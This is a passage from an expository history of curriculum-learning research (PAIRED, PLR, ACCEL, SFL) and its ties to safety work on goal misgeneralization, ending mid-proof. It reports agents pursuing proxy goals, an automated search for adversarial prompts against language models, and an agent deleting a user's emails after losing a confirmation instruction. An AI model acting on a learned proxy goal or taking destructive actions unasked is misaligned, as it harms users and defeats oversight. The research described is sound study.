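Wrong demonstrations first appear in Bhoopchand and colleagues' paper as evidence that the agent copied the expert accurately. Each task could be completed equally well in two orders, one the reverse of the other. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. The agent kept following when the expert switched to a wrong route halfway through, and it continued along a wrong route after the expert had shown it and disappeared. The researchers argued from these results that the agent's knowledge came from the expert.

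They also describe the last case in safety terms. When discussing the agent's limitations, they call it "objective misgeneralisation", cite Shah and colleagues' forthcoming paper and note that the agent "happily follows an incorrect demonstration". Shah and colleagues thank Edward Hughes for telling them about the case. Hughes helped manage the cultural-transmission team and was later the first author of the paper that defined open-endedness by novelty and learnability. The agent's developers therefore had the safety interpretation from the start, and at least one of them helped to spread it.

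Shah and colleagues added the tests with the anti-expert and the flipped view described earlier. Their anti-expert was wrong from the start and never left. They averaged the agent's score with this anti-expert over 100 random seeds.

Other DeepMind publications use only one of the two descriptions. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, a September 2022 overview, presents the agent as progress towards more general intelligence and does not mention wrong demonstrations. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, October 2022) presents the agent's behaviour as goal misgeneralization "that we didn't design". Nobody had arranged the training to produce the failure, so it is stronger evidence than CoinRun in that respect.

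### Knowing which levels to add

After watching the agent follow a wrong demonstration, Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed training it with a wider range of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had built the experiment around its position. In both cases, the researchers had to identify the misleading feature before adding levels to correct it.

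Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty is that developers must anticipate every relevant kind of variety. They imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she prefers video calls, but the assistant keeps booking tables and tries to talk her into going. Few developers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic in training. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their examples provide little evidence of how often goal misgeneralization occurs, because they designed many of them to show it.

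An adversary like PAIRED's could search for levels that reveal a wrong goal without anyone identifying the proxy first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested this idea in mazes modelled on Langosco and colleagues' design. But an adversary can vary only the parameters that a designer has left free. In the landscape with the coloured spheres, the curriculum could change how fast the expert moved and how often it disappeared, but every expert it supplied visited the spheres in the right order.

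## Curricula judged by levels solved, 2021 to 2024

While safety researchers were collecting examples of goal misgeneralization, open-endedness researchers at University College London, Facebook (later Meta), Oxford and DeepMind were looking for better ways to choose levels. Most of them replaced PAIRED's adversary, which learns to build levels from scratch and was the hardest part to train, with one that selects from randomly generated levels.

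### Replaying useful levels

The basic method is two months older than PAIRED. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, assumed no control over how levels are made, only the ability to return to a level used before. Their method, PLR, repeats four steps:

1. The program decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one.
2. If it replays, it favours levels with high scores. It also favours levels it has not used for a long time, because their scores may be out of date.
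3. The agent plays the level and learns from it.
4. The program gives the level a new score, which is the average size of the errors in the agent's predictions of its own return.

The predictions come from the agent's critic. Its errors are small in levels the agent has mastered, and also in levels far beyond the agent's ability, where the agent fails every time and the critic soon predicts failure correctly. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel expected the largest errors in levels at the limit of the agent's ability, so that replaying levels with large errors would produce a curriculum without an outside measure of difficulty. On Procgen, PLR significantly improved generalization in 10 of the 16 games.

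This version had no theory behind it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, supplied one by treating PLR as a form of UED. PAIRED's first author was a joint first author of this paper too. Their robust version of PLR differs in two ways, since it scores levels by estimated regret and the agent learns only from replayed levels:

1. Half the time, the program draws a new random level. The agent plays it but does not learn from it.
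2. The other half of the time, the program picks a level from a buffer, a store of several thousand levels, favouring those with high estimated regret. The agent plays it and learns.
3. In both cases the program updates the level's regret estimate. Once the buffer is full, a new level gets in only by outscoring the stored level that is least likely to be replayed.

Random levels pull the agent towards good average performance at the expense of its worst cases, which is a reason not to learn from them, even though ignoring half the data seems wasteful. Suppose a share p of the training levels maximizes regret, the rest are random, and returns lie between 0 and 1. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret can exceed the lowest achievable value by up to 2(1 − p). If half the levels are random, this limit is 1, which is no constraint because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. If the agent learns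 only from regret-maximizing levels, the limit is 0 and the policy is a minimax-regret policy. As with PAIRED, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

### Estimating regret without a second agent

Unlike PAIRED, robust PLR has no antagonist, so it has to estimate regret from the agent's own record. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues used two formulas:

Maximum Monte Carlo = average over time steps of (R_max − V(sₜ))

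Positive value loss = average over time steps of max(Aₜ, 0)

R_max is the highest return the agent has had in the level, and V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction at step t. Aₜ measures how much better the agent did after step t than the critic predicted. It is a weighted sum of the errors δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ) from step t onwards, with less weight on later errors.

The first formula can estimate regret well or badly in the example of the half-trained mouse in the winding maze, where the best possible return is 0.974. If the mouse has taken the shortest path once and the critic now predicts 0.3 throughout, the estimate is 0.674, which is close to the true regret as long as the critic is accurate. If the mouse has never reached the cheese, the true regret is 0.974, but R_max is 0, so the estimate can't be above 0 unless the critic predicts a negative return. Positive value loss is also near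 0 in this case, because nothing ever goes better than predicted. If the mouse always takes the shortest path but a poor critic predicts only 0.5, the estimate is 0.474 when the true regret is 0.

### Race tracks and larger mazes

The main test of robust PLR was a car-racing game. The training tracks were random closed curves, and the test tracks were copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which are too complex for the random generator to produce. A car earns up to 1,000 points for covering the whole track and loses 0.1 points per time step. These are the average returns on the test tracks over ten training runs:

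| Training method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 534 |
| PLR | 408 |
| Domain randomization | 341 |
| PAIRED | 19 |

Robust PLR beat ordinary PLR even though its agents learned from only half as much driving. PAIRED's adversary found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the protagonist, and its protagonists could not drive even the game's original tracks.

The maze results also weaken the original case for PAIRED. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* notes in its appendix that in the 2020 comparison, domain randomization could place only 25 blocks while PAIRED could place 50. When both could place 50, domain randomization did better than PAIRED, because random mazes with that many blocks are complex enough to teach navigation. The researchers therefore ran their main comparison with 25 blocks for every method. Average returns over eight test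 mazes were 0.6 for robust PLR, 0.4 for domain randomization and 0.2 for PAIRED.

Robust PLR can only keep what the random generator happens to produce, and useful levels become rarer as the number of free parameters grows. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, dealt with this by editing levels. This is the paper that CHAI's notice of May 2022 described. Their algorithm, ACCEL, keeps robust PLR's buffer and adds a step after each replay:

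1. The agent plays a high-regret level from the buffer and learns from it.
2. The program makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the target.
3. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it.
4. If the edited level's estimated regret is high enough, it joins the buffer and can be edited again later.

The method relies on similar levels having similar regret, so a small change to a useful level often produces another. In the maze experiments, it started from empty rooms and built up complexity through many rounds of editing.

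Parker-Holder and colleagues then tested the agents on randomly generated mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any they had trained on. ACCEL's agents reached the target in 53% of attempts and robust PLR's in 25%, averaged over five training runs with 100 test mazes each. Agents trained by the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping a wall on one side until the target appeared. Parker-Holder and colleagues described the results as progress towards more generally capable agents. DeepMind applied the same general idea on a much larger scale to train AdA.

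### Icy roads

A curriculum shows an agent difficult situations more often than they occur in reality, and the agent may learn to act as if they were common. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that trains on too many icy roads and then drives very slowly in fine weather.

"Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design" (2022) uses a simple game to show that a curriculum can harm an agent by changing how often each outcome occurs in training. The agent goes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one of them is correct, and nothing in the level indicates which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 points, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and earns 10. The best policy is to always eat the banana, which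 earns 3.0 points on average, against 2.1 for the apple. Robust PLR kept changing which fruit was usually correct, because this kept regret high, and its agents did worse than those trained by domain randomization. The remedy was to let the curriculum control the number of rooms but draw the correct fruit at its true frequency.

This remedy has a cost when the rare condition needs practice. If a curriculum can't choose icy roads, a car may never learn to drive on ice. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's situation and redraws the unseen ice at a realistic frequency, given what the car has met so far. The agent learns from the outcome in this second simulator. The researchers tested it on the Formula One tracks with invisible ice, which realistically covers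 about 6% of a track on average:

| Training method | Average return, realistic ice | Average return, 40% ice |
|---|---|---|
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |
| Robust PLR, ice at its true frequency | 618 | 75 |
| Domain randomization | 581 | 95 |
| Robust PLR | 543 | 43 |

Robust PLR did worst in both conditions. It had shown the agents less ice than domain randomization did, so too much ice doesn't explain the result. Regret estimates were probably higher on dry tracks, because cars can earn more reward there and so have more to lose.

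SAMPLR requires a simulator that can be reset to any state and knowledge of how often the hidden condition really occurs. The problem it solves arises only when the agent can't observe that condition. The mouse has a complete map of its maze, so a curriculum that often moved the cheese would not mislead it in this way, as long as training still included mazes with the cheese in the corner.

### When the highest regret can't fall

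Hidden information also causes a problem for minimax regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with a target at the end of one arm. The agent can't tell which arm, and it gets 1 for choosing correctly and −1 otherwise. It can do no better than guess, which gives an average return of 0, so its regret is 1 compared with a policy that goes to the correct arm. Other mazes in the same environment give 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, so regret there is never above 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore choose T-mazes forever. The agent learns nothing more from them and may never learn to solve the other mazes, yet its policy satisfies the definition of minimax regret.

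Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Their refined objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, builds a policy in rounds:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and note which levels the adversary uses.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those levels.
3. Let a new adversary maximize regret over the remaining levels, while the agent changes only its behaviour in other situations.
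4. Repeat until some adversary has used every level.

"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" proves that each round of its procedure keeps the original limit on worst-case regret and never raises the highest regret among the remaining levels. Its algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates the procedure with a few buffers, each used for a fixed amount of training.

One test compared Robust PLR with ReMiDi on a game with 64 levers, where the correct lever gives 1 and any other gives −1. The adversary can hide which lever is correct, which makes the rewards ten times as large. An agent that guesses has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, but at most 2 when it is visible. Robust PLR favors levels with high regret, so it trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its agents failed even when they could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agents did equally badly when the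 answer was hidden but always chose correctly when it was visible.

Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce stagnation, which they acknowledge had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. In many of those benchmarks, one policy could do well in every level. They also suggest that errors in estimating regret had made stagnation less likely, since a program with inaccurate estimates doesn't get stuck on the levels with the highest true regret.

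### Levels solved half the time

Later that year, in *No Regrets*, another Oxford group (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) measured how inaccurate the estimates were. They had found that leading UED methods did no better than domain randomization at teaching several simulated robots to navigate around obstacles. To find out why, they took an agent trained with PLR in the single-robot version and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly by how often the agent solved them, from never to always. Maximum Monte Carlo scores tended to rise slightly with the agent's success rate, though a regret estimate should fall. Positive value loss was so noisy that many mastered levels got high priority. The researchers suspect that the critic's predictions were poor, because a robot that senses only the distances to nearby obstacles has little basis for predicting its return.

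They replaced regret with learnability, a score that other researchers had proposed in 2023:

learnability = p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate in the level. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% or 90% it is 0.09. Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance of getting a useful success and 1 − p as the room for improvement. A maze that the mouse never solves scores 0, whether the cheese is walled off or the mouse always runs to the corner instead.

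Their algorithm, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), works as follows with its default settings:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and have the agent play each for 2,000 time steps without learning, to measure p.
2. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability.
3. Train for 50 rounds, with half the levels from this set and half drawn at random.
4. Repeat with the updated agent.

Rutherford and colleagues also changed how they tested agents, arguing that a few hand-designed mazes are an arbitrary sample and a poor measure of worst-case performance. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found the small percentage where a given agent did worst, and ran the agent on those levels again so that bad luck in the first round didn't affect its score. With a single robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but SFL's agents did better on their worst levels. In the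 standard mazes, most methods were about equal on hand-designed layouts, but SFL's agents again did better on their worst levels.

One method compared with SFL scored solvable levels by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, which is close to true regret. It was impractical because it required knowing which levels were solvable, but it was the only method to match SFL in both single-robot tests. This suggests that regret was a good target and that the problem was how it had been estimated.

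SFL needs many extra plays to measure success rates, and it applies only in deterministic environments where each attempt either succeeds or fails.

### Convergence and newer estimates

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL all begin with the condition that training reaches an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, removed that condition by simplifying the adversary. It no longer builds levels but assigns a probability to each level in a fixed set, and it maximizes

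(average score of the levels it picks) + α × (entropy of its probabilities)

The entropy term is larger when the probabilities are more even, so it discourages the adversary from putting all the probability on one level. The adversary then has a single best distribution over levels for any given agent, and can find it efficiently. If the adversary also learns much faster than the agent, training provably reaches a policy that small adjustments can hardly improve.

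This is weaker than minimax regret, because a very different policy might still be better. The proof also covers only scores that rise exactly as the agent's return falls, which includes regret but not learnability. In their experiments, Monette and colleagues dropped some of the proof's assumptions, for example by replacing low-scoring levels during training. Their method did better than earlier ones in two of three environments. In the standard mazes, where they could calculate regret exactly, training on regret gave clearly the best worst-case results. In a harder environment, their method beat the others only when it scored levels by learnability.

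In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out that both standard formulas for estimating regret depend on the agent doing well at least occasionally, so they overlook the hardest levels. Their formula measures drops in the critic's predictions. If a mouse gets close to the cheese, its critic predicts 0.9, and the mouse then wanders off and gets nothing, the drop of 0.9 suggests that a better policy was available. To avoid rewarding impossible levels, they set the score to 0 wherever the agent has never succeeded. The new estimate improved every UED method they tried, in mazes where a few levels require finding a key to open a door. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses learnability instead.

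A good choice of levels may not help an agent that has become harder to train. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) followed agents through two billion steps of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex tasks, PLR kept prioritizing levels with low learnability, which the agents rarely solved. Meanwhile, the numbers inside the agents' networks grew, and their critics became worse at ranking outcomes. Limiting the size of those numbers and changing how the critic learns improved results under PLR, SFL and ACCEL, even though the rules for choosing levels stayed the same. The paper doesn't establish that the network problems caused the poor performance.

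### The question behind the scores

All these researchers judged a curriculum by the agent's returns or solve rates, usually in levels it had not trained on. They wanted to know how far an agent's competence extends, and the worst-case tests measured this in the levels where it is weakest. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues connect this to safety at the end of their 2021 paper. They expect agents in the real world to make many mistakes when conditions vary unexpectedly, and hope that more robust training will make them "safer, more reliable".

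Solve rates suit that purpose, since a robot that misses its destination has failed whatever the reason. But some of the benchmarks would not have exposed an agent like the corner mouse. One of the 16 Procgen games used to test PLR was the standard version of CoinRun, which puts the coin at the end of the level in both training and testing, so an agent that has learned only to run to the end gets a full score.

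## Researchers who linked open-endedness and safety groups, 2020 to 2026

Several researchers who developed these curricula also had ties to safety groups. Homepages, joint papers and acknowledgements show who worked together and roughly when, but where someone got an idea usually has to be inferred from dates and shared authors.

### From Berkeley to DeepMind

Michael Dennis, the first author of the PAIRED paper, has long worked in both fields. According to a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Dennis was a doctoral student of Stuart Russell's at CHAI and is now a research scientist on Google DeepMind's open-endedness team. The work there has included Genie 1 and 2, models that generate interactive virtual environments. The profile lists Dennis's current interest as "safe and controllable open-ended systems" and mentions decision theory, game theory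 and the study of problem specifications, all of which PAIRED drew on.

Dennis was working with open-endedness researchers by 2021, when the robust PLR paper appeared. ML Anthology's publication list, *Dennis, Michael*, adds ACCEL and SAMPLR in 2022 and a 2023 paper on stabilizing UED with a learned adversary like PAIRED's. Minqi Jiang, Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel, who now leads DeepMind's open-endedness team, co-authored all three of these later papers.

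Dennis's vocabulary didn't change to match each employer's field. Dennis wrote mainly about robustness and transfer while at a safety centre, and worked on the goal misgeneralization paper later, while on an open-endedness team.

### A fellowship project in Cambridge

Karim Abdel Sadek started in theoretical computer science, with a first paper on algorithms that use predictions to manage a computer's cache. According to Abdel Sadek's homepage, the work on goal misgeneralization began on 15 February 2024, during a master's degree in Amsterdam. Abdel Sadek started it with Usman Anwar at the Krueger AI Safety Lab, which was then at the University of Cambridge, and joined the lab as an intern that summer. The homepage lists Dennis, Anwar and David Krueger, the head of the lab, as supervisors.

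The ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge programme for research on AI safety and governance, supported the internship. The fellowship's *Our Fellows* gives the project's title as "Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Regret-based Auto-curricula generation". An auto-curriculum is a curriculum that a program generates, so the title already presents UED as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. The resulting paper appeared at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2025 under a title ending in "Minimax Regret", which names the training objective rather than the method.

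The seven authors gave these affiliations:

| Author | Affiliation on the 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| Karim Abdel Sadek | University of California, Berkeley, and University of Amsterdam |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | University of Oxford |
| Usman Anwar | University of Cambridge |
| Hannah Erlebach | University College London |
| Christian Schroeder de Witt | University of Oxford |
| David Krueger | Mila, University of Montreal |
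| Michael Dennis | Google DeepMind |

More of the authors had worked in Krueger's lab than the list of universities shows. Farrugia-Roberts, who shares first authorship with Abdel Sadek, was a research assistant there before starting a doctorate in 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *Matthew Farrugia-Roberts*. Krueger moved to Montreal later. The profile *David Krueger*, from CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that funds Krueger's chair, describes work on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI and lists the 2022 paper on coins, cheese and keys among Krueger's publications. Several curriculum researchers were also at Erlebach's university, but that alone is weak evidence that Erlebach had a connection with them.

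Krueger had co-written the paper that demonstrated goal misgeneralization, and Dennis had co-written the papers that introduced PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL. It is reasonable to infer that the two supervisors brought these subjects together, but neither Abdel Sadek's homepage nor the fellowship's list identifies who suggested combining them. The idea could have had more than one source, since Paul Christiano had proposed an adversarial search for malign failures in 2018.

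Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that earlier work had promoted UED for learning from less experience and for extending an agent's capabilities to new situations, and they add goal misgeneralization as another use. For the earlier uses, they cite the three papers that introduced PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL. Dennis co-wrote all three, as well as the paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

The project's acknowledgements name more people from both fields. Lauro Langosco took part in discussions, and Samuel Coward, who co-wrote the paper on regret stagnation, gave advice about training algorithms. Rohin Shah gave feedback, and had also discussed PAIRED with its authors in 2020. Acknowledgements don't show what effect, if any, such conversations had on the research.

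### Shorts and ice cream

The acknowledgements also thank Robert Kirk, who moved from open-endedness towards safety. Kirk belonged to Rocktäschel's group at University College London and was first author of the 2021 survey of generalization, written with Amy Zhang, Edward Grefenstette and Rocktäschel. Kirk also helped develop MiniHack, a toolkit for building reinforcement-learning tasks from the computer game NetHack. An early version of Kirk's homepage lists generalization, robustness and AI safety as interests.

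Kirk and Krueger argue in their 2022 essay *Causal Confusion as an Argument against the Scaling Hypothesis* that training larger predictive models on larger fixed datasets may not produce a reliable basis for action. Their example is a person who tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny. A model trained only on data about the clothes and purchases may treat wearing shorts as the cause of buying ice cream.

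Suppose that when the person wears shorts, the chance of ice cream is 90% on a sunny day and 25% otherwise. If s is the share of shorts-wearing days that are sunny, the best prediction from shorts alone is

P(ice cream given shorts) = 0.90 × s + 0.25 × (1 − s)

This gives 77% in a place where s is 80%, and 38% where s is 20%. A model that can't observe the weather or the place has to use one number for both. Adding data from more places changes that number but can't make it right everywhere. The error matters more once the model starts to act, because persuading someone to put on shorts won't make them buy ice cream.

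Kirk and Krueger also separated capability failures from goal misgeneralization, which they thought could result from a model's confusion about things related to its goals. They expected causal confusion to hinder highly competent systems less than it hinders systems that reason with human concepts, and therefore considered it especially bad for alignment.

Readers disputed both parts of the argument. One pointed out that the training data contain a lot of human writing about causes, from which a model could learn that correlation is not causation. Kirk and Krueger's side accepted that models would learn to imitate such reasoning but doubted that they would do so robustly. Another reader thought the problem was much more about capabilities than alignment. The reply was that a badly confused system probably wouldn't count as artificial general intelligence, which partly concedes the point.

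The essay originally used "objective misgeneralisation", and in the same exchange a reader asked why it didn't use the standard phrase. The reader was told that the essay would switch to "goal misgeneralisation", and that this had not been the standard term for very long.

The argument resembles the hidden-ice problem that Jiang, Dennis and others addressed with SAMPLR in the same year, but hidden common causes are a standard subject in statistics, so the resemblance doesn't establish influence. The argument also doesn't rule out a curriculum for the corner mouse, whose map always shows the cheese.

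Kirk later moved to language models. Kirk's code page includes experiments on how fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, affects their generalization. According to MATS, Kirk completed the doctorate in January 2025 and became acting lead of the alignment red-teaming sub-team at the UK AI Security Institute. Red-teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. The sub-team tests models for tendencies that could contribute to a loss of human control. Krueger had also worked at the institute, as a research director.

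### Open-ended search for unsafe prompts

Other researchers used search methods from open-endedness in safety testing but did not describe their work in terms of goals. Samvelyan's thesis, which Rocktäschel supervised, for example, begins with environments and curricula for training agents, then turns to finding weaknesses in agents that other people have already trained. In the thesis, Samvelyan thanks Kirk as a member of the same group and Dennis as a close collaborator.

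One chapter tests TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas and stores difficult game situations by which area the ball is in and which of several reference policies was used. Like ACCEL, it makes small changes to stored situations and keeps the results with higher estimated regret, but it estimates regret by comparing TiZero with a reference policy.

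The program maps situations in which TiZero plays badly, including some where it makes mistakes involving the offside rule. The program uses regret to diagnose TiZero, which does not learn during the search.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) then moved from football situations to text. *Rainbow Teaming* describes a search for adversarial prompts, which are inputs that lead a language model to produce undesirable answers. The search repeatedly alters stored prompts, and a second model judges which are more effective. It builds a varied archive because a large set of similar attacks would reveal only one weakness. Five of the group, Samvelyan, Jiang, Parker-Holder, Rocktäschel and Jakob Foerster, had co-written the ACCEL paper.

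Samvelyan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the resulting data made language models safer without damaging their other abilities. The thesis reports that the method was used to evaluate Meta's Llama 3 models and improve their safety. This is direct evidence that techniques from open-endedness reached safety work before the 2025 paper on goal misgeneralization.

Samvelyan describes all these projects as research on robustness. However, a model may give an unsafe answer because it misunderstood the request or because it understood the request and helped. The search targets both kinds of answer without having to distinguish them.

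### Creativity, control and unpredictability

Open-endedness researchers had meanwhile developed their own account of the danger. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether people can control a creative search closely enough to make its products safe. They distinguish the experimenter's ideal objective, the incentives that drive the search, and the incentives of the agents it produces. Biological evolution, for example, favours survival and reproduction, but the humans it produced pursue proxies such as food and sex.

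The three of them recognize that proxies can go wrong. They note that in rich countries, more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. They class this as a robustness problem, in which an agent's incentives stop making sense when its environment changes. Safety researchers later called a similar problem goal misgeneralization.

But Ecoffet and colleagues also see value in the gap between what a search rewards and what the agents it produces pursue. Humans can question their inherited desires and pursue justice or knowledge instead of having as many children as possible. The researchers argue that nearly everything of moral worth depends on this freedom, and that it may even be desirable for artificial agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them. The corner mouse's departure from the training reward is a mistake, but on their view, a method that removed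 every such departure would risk removing some good ones.

Ecoffet and colleagues are mainly concerned with how to control open-ended search. They compare the designer of a search to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives without choosing the products. The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected. The researchers offer few confident recommendations and propose experiments to learn more. One would split a search into several copies with different random seeds and measure how far they diverge. Another would require a search to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

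Hughes and colleagues, all at DeepMind, returned to the subject in 2024, with Dennis as joint first author. They call open-ended systems "increasingly unpredictable by design" and want safety research to proceed alongside development. One argument for this comes from their definition of open-endedness, which requires learnability. If people can no longer keep up with a system, it stops being open-ended for them and becomes harder to supervise. This is a better argument for keeping systems understandable than for keeping them safe, since people could learn to predict a system's harmful outputs and still be unable to prevent them.

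Their safety discussion includes one sentence on goal misgeneralization, which they list with specification gaming as an example of the risks from AI agency. As remedies, they suggest safer exploration and limits on side effects. They do not propose regret-based curricula, although Dennis was supervising a project that year on using them against goal misgeneralization. They group the risks much as a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and Krueger does, and they cite that report. Critch also co-authored the PAIRED paper. The citation is a documented link between the groups, but it concerns human oversight and effects on society rather than proxy goals.

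Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, put unpredictability first in their list of risks. They derive it from Hughes and colleagues' definition of novelty. Let L(t, u) be the expected error of an observer who has watched a system until time t and predicts what it will produce at a later time u. Novelty requires that

for every t and every later u, there is a still later v with L(t, v) > L(t, u)

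By definition, however far ahead the observer looks, something harder to predict comes later. This doesn't imply danger, since a program that produced ever stranger but harmless pictures could meet the same condition.

Sheth and colleagues add a measure of harm to connect novelty with safety. In their formula, safety certification fails if the expected harm is below an acceptable limit for one future product but above it for a later one. Both expectations use what the observer knows at time t, so the formula describes a danger that the observer already expects on average. It doesn't cover complete surprises, though unpredictability makes those the most worrying.

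Their examples come from OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. One agent began deleting a user's emails after the software compressed the agent's working memory and dropped an instruction to ask for confirmation first. The agent kept working at its task, so its failure seems different from the lost mouse's. But the immediate cause was a missing instruction, not a proxy goal learned in training.

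Sheth and colleagues cite the work on goal misgeneralization. They regard it as part of an older approach to alignment, in which a system optimizes an explicit objective and may learn a different goal. They argue that open-ended systems have no fixed objective, so aligning them can't consist of matching a policy to a predefined reward. If they are right, minimax regret can't be applied directly to such systems, because regret depends on a reward function.

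The claim does not hold for some systems that Hughes and colleagues count as open-ended. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, kept producing strategies that surprised human experts while pursuing the fixed objective of winning. AdA learned from a changing selection of tasks, but the curriculum still needed a way to score its performance on them. Regret is still defined in such systems, and an adversary can search for situations where it is high.

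## The 2025 proof that minimax regret prevents goal misgeneralization

Abdel Sadek and colleagues open their 2025 paper with two requirements for safe generalization: an agent has to act capably in new situations, and it has to use its capabilities to pursue the goal its designer intended. Earlier papers on unsupervised environment design (UED) dealt with the first. Parker-Holder and colleagues, for example, describe an agent trained to equilibrium as "capable of solving all solvable environments". Mead and colleagues still described the guarantee in almost the same words in 2026.

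The argument that UED also helps with the second requirement starts with an agent that pursues a proxy goal in a level where it conflicts with the true goal. The agent gets much less reward there than it could, so its regret is high. An adversary that searches for high regret will keep choosing such levels until the agent changes its behaviour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this reasoning into theorems about two training objectives. The usual objective, maximum expected value (MEV), maximizes average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax expected regret (MMER), the objective behind PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL, minimizes regret on whichever distribution of levels makes it largest.

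### Which mazes separate the cheese from the corner

The theorems treat the reward function as separate from the environment, so two goals can apply to the same mazes. They also assume that there are finitely many levels, states and actions, and that the policy sees the whole level, as the mouse sees the whole maze on its map.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than C. For the mouse, the mazes divide as follows:

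| Maze | Distinguishing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, with a path to it | No | The shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese |
| Cheese in the corner, with no path to it | No | Every policy gets 0 for both goals |
| Cheese elsewhere, with paths to both cheese and corner | Yes | A mouse can go to the corner and stay there |
| Cheese elsewhere, with a path to the cheese but none to the corner | Yes | Every policy gets 0 for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese |
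| Cheese elsewhere, with no path to it | No | Every policy gets 0 for the true goal |

If walls seal off the corner, no mouse can score above 0 for the proxy, so the lost mouse and a mouse that fetches the cheese are both optimal for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing because some proxy-optimal policies do badly by the true goal in them, but others may do well.

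The constant C sets how large the loss must be. A mouse that never reaches the cheese loses more than 0.9 whenever the cheese is at most 106 moves away, so C = 0.9 covers nearly every maze where the mouse can reach cheese outside the corner. Levels with smaller losses fit neither definition. In the game of keys and chests, for example, an agent that collects too many keys may lose only a little because it opens its chests slightly late.

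In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. They assume that an agent can train in a distinguishing level once the adversary has found it, and that the reward there is correct, which is easier to ensure in a simulated maze than in most other settings. They don't assume that anyone knows the proxy or can recognize a distinguishing level.

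### Theorem 1: what a good average allows

Training usually stops before it reaches a perfect policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming that training may produce any policy whose score is within a tolerance ε of the best possible score. They interpret longer training as a smaller ε.

The case against MEV depends on this tolerance whenever training includes distinguishing levels. Since the policy sees the level, a perfect MEV policy takes the shortest path to the cheese in every solvable maze that could appear in training. If the cheese is away from the corner in one solvable maze in a million, a mouse that always goes to the corner is no longer a perfect MEV policy, but its expected value is still within a millionth of the maximum.

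In 2020, Dennis and colleagues had argued against optimizing the average for a different reason. In their example of the specialist and the generalist, even perfect optimization would choose the specialist, which fails in one level out of five. Perfect optimization would choose the right mouse in the maze example, where the danger is that training stops just short of perfect.

Theorem 1 applies when returns for both goals lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε. Under those conditions, there is a policy within ε of the best average return in training that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls short of the best true return there by more than β × C. The proof constructs it:

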